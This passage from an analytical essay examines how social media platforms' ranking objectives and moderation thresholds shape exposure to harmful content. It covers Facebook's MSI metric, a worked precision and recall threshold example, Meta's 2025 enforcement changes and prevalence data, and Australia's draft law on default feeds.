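
The table probably understates the losses from such changes. Companies have more reason to publish successes, and the only clear loss in the table became public through a leak. In the browser experiment that hid toxic posts, people also used Facebook less.

In April 2020, Facebook staff proposed extending the removal of downstream meaningful social interactions (MSI) beyond civic and health content. According to a leaked memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The change could therefore be rejected for lowering MSI, the same metric that had rewarded the angry posts.

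The platforms dispute this account. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. YouTube argues that borderline videos lose it money, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. In a 2021 staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook defended the 2018 weights as based on research into well-being. It added that American polarisation began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation has fallen in some countries where many people use social media.

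These arguments are partly convincing, though a feed can do harm without polarising a country. The 2018 change did reduce time spent on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had said it would, so its aim can't have been to maximise time. But according to the leaked documents, Facebook also made the change because comments were falling.

### How a threshold settles doubtful cases

A platform can also change only how sure it must be before acting, while keeping its objective, rules and predictions the same. A moderation classifier estimates the probability that each post is harmful, and the platform compares that probability with one or more thresholds. It might remove posts above 0.95 and demote those between 0.5 and 0.95.

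Suppose people publish 100,000 posts a day and the classifier is perfectly calibrated:

| Probability of harm | Posts | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 95,000 | 950 | 94,050 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the platform demotes 2,000 posts, 525 of which are harmless, and misses 1,850 harmful posts. With a threshold of 0.9, it demotes only 500 posts, 25 of which are harmless, but misses 2,850 harmful ones.

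Precision, the share of demotions that are correct, rises from 74% to 95%. Recall, the share of harmful posts that the platform catches, falls from 44% to 14%. The platform could report that incorrect demotions had fallen by 95%, even though the classifier had not improved.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. If a wrong demotion costs c and a missed harmful post costs h, the platform should act when

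probability of harm > c / (c + h)

The right threshold for demotion is 0.5 if a wrong demotion and a missed harm are equally bad, and 0.9 if a wrong demotion is nine times as bad. Calibration makes the probabilities reliable, but someone has to decide how bad each error is.

The threshold also determines what a platform does with posts it is unsure about. Suppose two platforms use the same well-calibrated classifier, and 1,000 posts contain new slang that it can't interpret. It gives each post a 40% chance of being harmful, and 400 of them are. If the first platform shows posts unless it is 90% sure they are harmful, it will show all 1,000. If the second shows posts only when it is 90% sure they are harmless, it will show none, wrongly hiding 600 harmless posts.

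A platform could instead cut the reach of all these posts by 40%. That would reduce exposure to harmful and harmless posts by the same proportion, and it could give reviewers some more time for the posts that still spread. Conformal methods don't determine which default a platform should use either, since it can use them to limit missed harms or mistaken demotions.

### Meta asks for more confidence

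In January 2025, Meta moved further towards leaving posts up by default. Zuckerberg said in a video, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, that its filters made too many mistakes and would now need "much higher confidence before taking down content". The filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, while Meta would wait for someone to report less severe ones.

Meta had reason to worry about mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and 10% to 20% of those removals may have been wrong. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed this admission and cited reports that Meta's systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

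Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company had since cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But Social Media Today objects that a platform enforcing less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement doesn't improve.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. If the American error rate fell from between 10% and 20% to about 10%, removals must have fallen by at least half to produce a 75% drop in mistakes. Much of that drop probably came from removing less content.

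To measure what it misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. It says prevalence has stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
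| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| End of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure has roughly tripled, but because the labelling changed, it is impossible to say how much of the rise people experienced. Still, Meta itself attributes part of the early 2025 increase to its effort to make fewer mistakes. The fall at the end of that year, reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), also suggests that automatic detection affects exposure.

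When a rule is clear, a platform can reduce unwanted content by detecting it better, without changing its objective. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity that its older systems had missed. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision stayed near 91%.

Outside figures for 2025 are worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments tripled after the change. According to Social Media Today, violent threats rose from 1,800 in the six months before the change to 7,600 in the six months after, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000. Bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900,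 according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

Meta replied, in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both claims could be right, because comments to a few hundred politicians barely affect an average over everything people view. Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, and posts that the rules now allow don't count towards prevalence.

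A weakness of CCDH's comparison is that a new president took office in the same month, which could have made people angrier at Congress under any moderation policy. Comparing replies to the same politicians on a platform with unchanged rules would help separate the two causes.

According to *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta also cited steady prevalence when the Nexus Project reported that new Instagram accounts soon had feeds full of antisemitism. Prevalence is an average, so it can hide this kind of exposure. If one user in 10,000 had a feed that was half hateful, and everyone viewed the same amount, prevalence would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. That rise might not show in Meta's published figures, which are ranges 0.01 points wide.

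Waiting for reports may be the weakest part of the policy. In Nextdoor's first trial, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would probably remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, and Grüning and Katsaros think this is because people had often read a comment before anyone reported it. The second trial scored posts immediately, but it also tested different content with a different classifier, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Even so, a delay would weaken any filter on a fast-moving feed.

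### Turning ranking off

Some governments and campaigners would prefer to let people avoid the ranking formula. On September 8, 2026, Australia published a draft law, the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill (Sinha, 2026, *Australia's draft digital duty-of-care law targets social-media algorithms*). It would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one that includes algorithmic recommendations or one that shows posts from friends and creators they follow. The maximum penalty would be A$109.2 million (Fortune, 2026).

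The proposal would not make the chronological feed everyone's default. Communications minister Anika Wells told reporters that many Australians enjoy the algorithm or find it useful and will want to keep it, according to Nukta. The Australian Greens and the advocacy group Teach Us Consent want personalised feeds to be off unless people turn them on. As of September, the government planned to introduce the bill to parliament later in the year, according to Information Age.

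Making the followed-accounts feed the default, rather than an option, could matter a great deal because many people keep the default. In the earlier example, hostile posts made up 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the chronological one. If one user in five chooses the followed-accounts feed, the average share falls to 11.2%. If that feed is the default and four in five keep it, the average falls to 8.8%. Both reductions could be smaller if the final law lets platforms rank followed accounts by engagement.

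In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) notes that, according to platforms, people say they prefer unranked feeds but always engage less with them. Hutchinson asks whether that would be a bad thing, since people might spend less time scrolling. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that when Facebook turned ranking off for some users as a test, their experience got worse but the company made more money. So a chronological feed doesn't necessarily reduce revenue, and higher revenue doesn't show that people like their feed.

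Chronological feeds seem to have small effects on politics. In the 2020 election experiment, people with chronological Facebook feeds were less likely to like political posts or mention candidates. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that their political knowledge and their likelihood of signing petitions or attending rallies didn't change. Tech Policy Press notes that Facebook's leaked papers never treated a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative, partly because Facebook's mix of posts works well only with ranking.

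A chronological feed removes the engagement objective and the prediction errors together, so if hostile posts fell, researchers could not tell which of the two had caused them. They could still learn something if Australia's law required platforms to randomize which option the notice lists first. People who saw the followed-accounts option first would probably choose it a little more often, and researchers could then compare what the two groups saw and how they felt about it months later.
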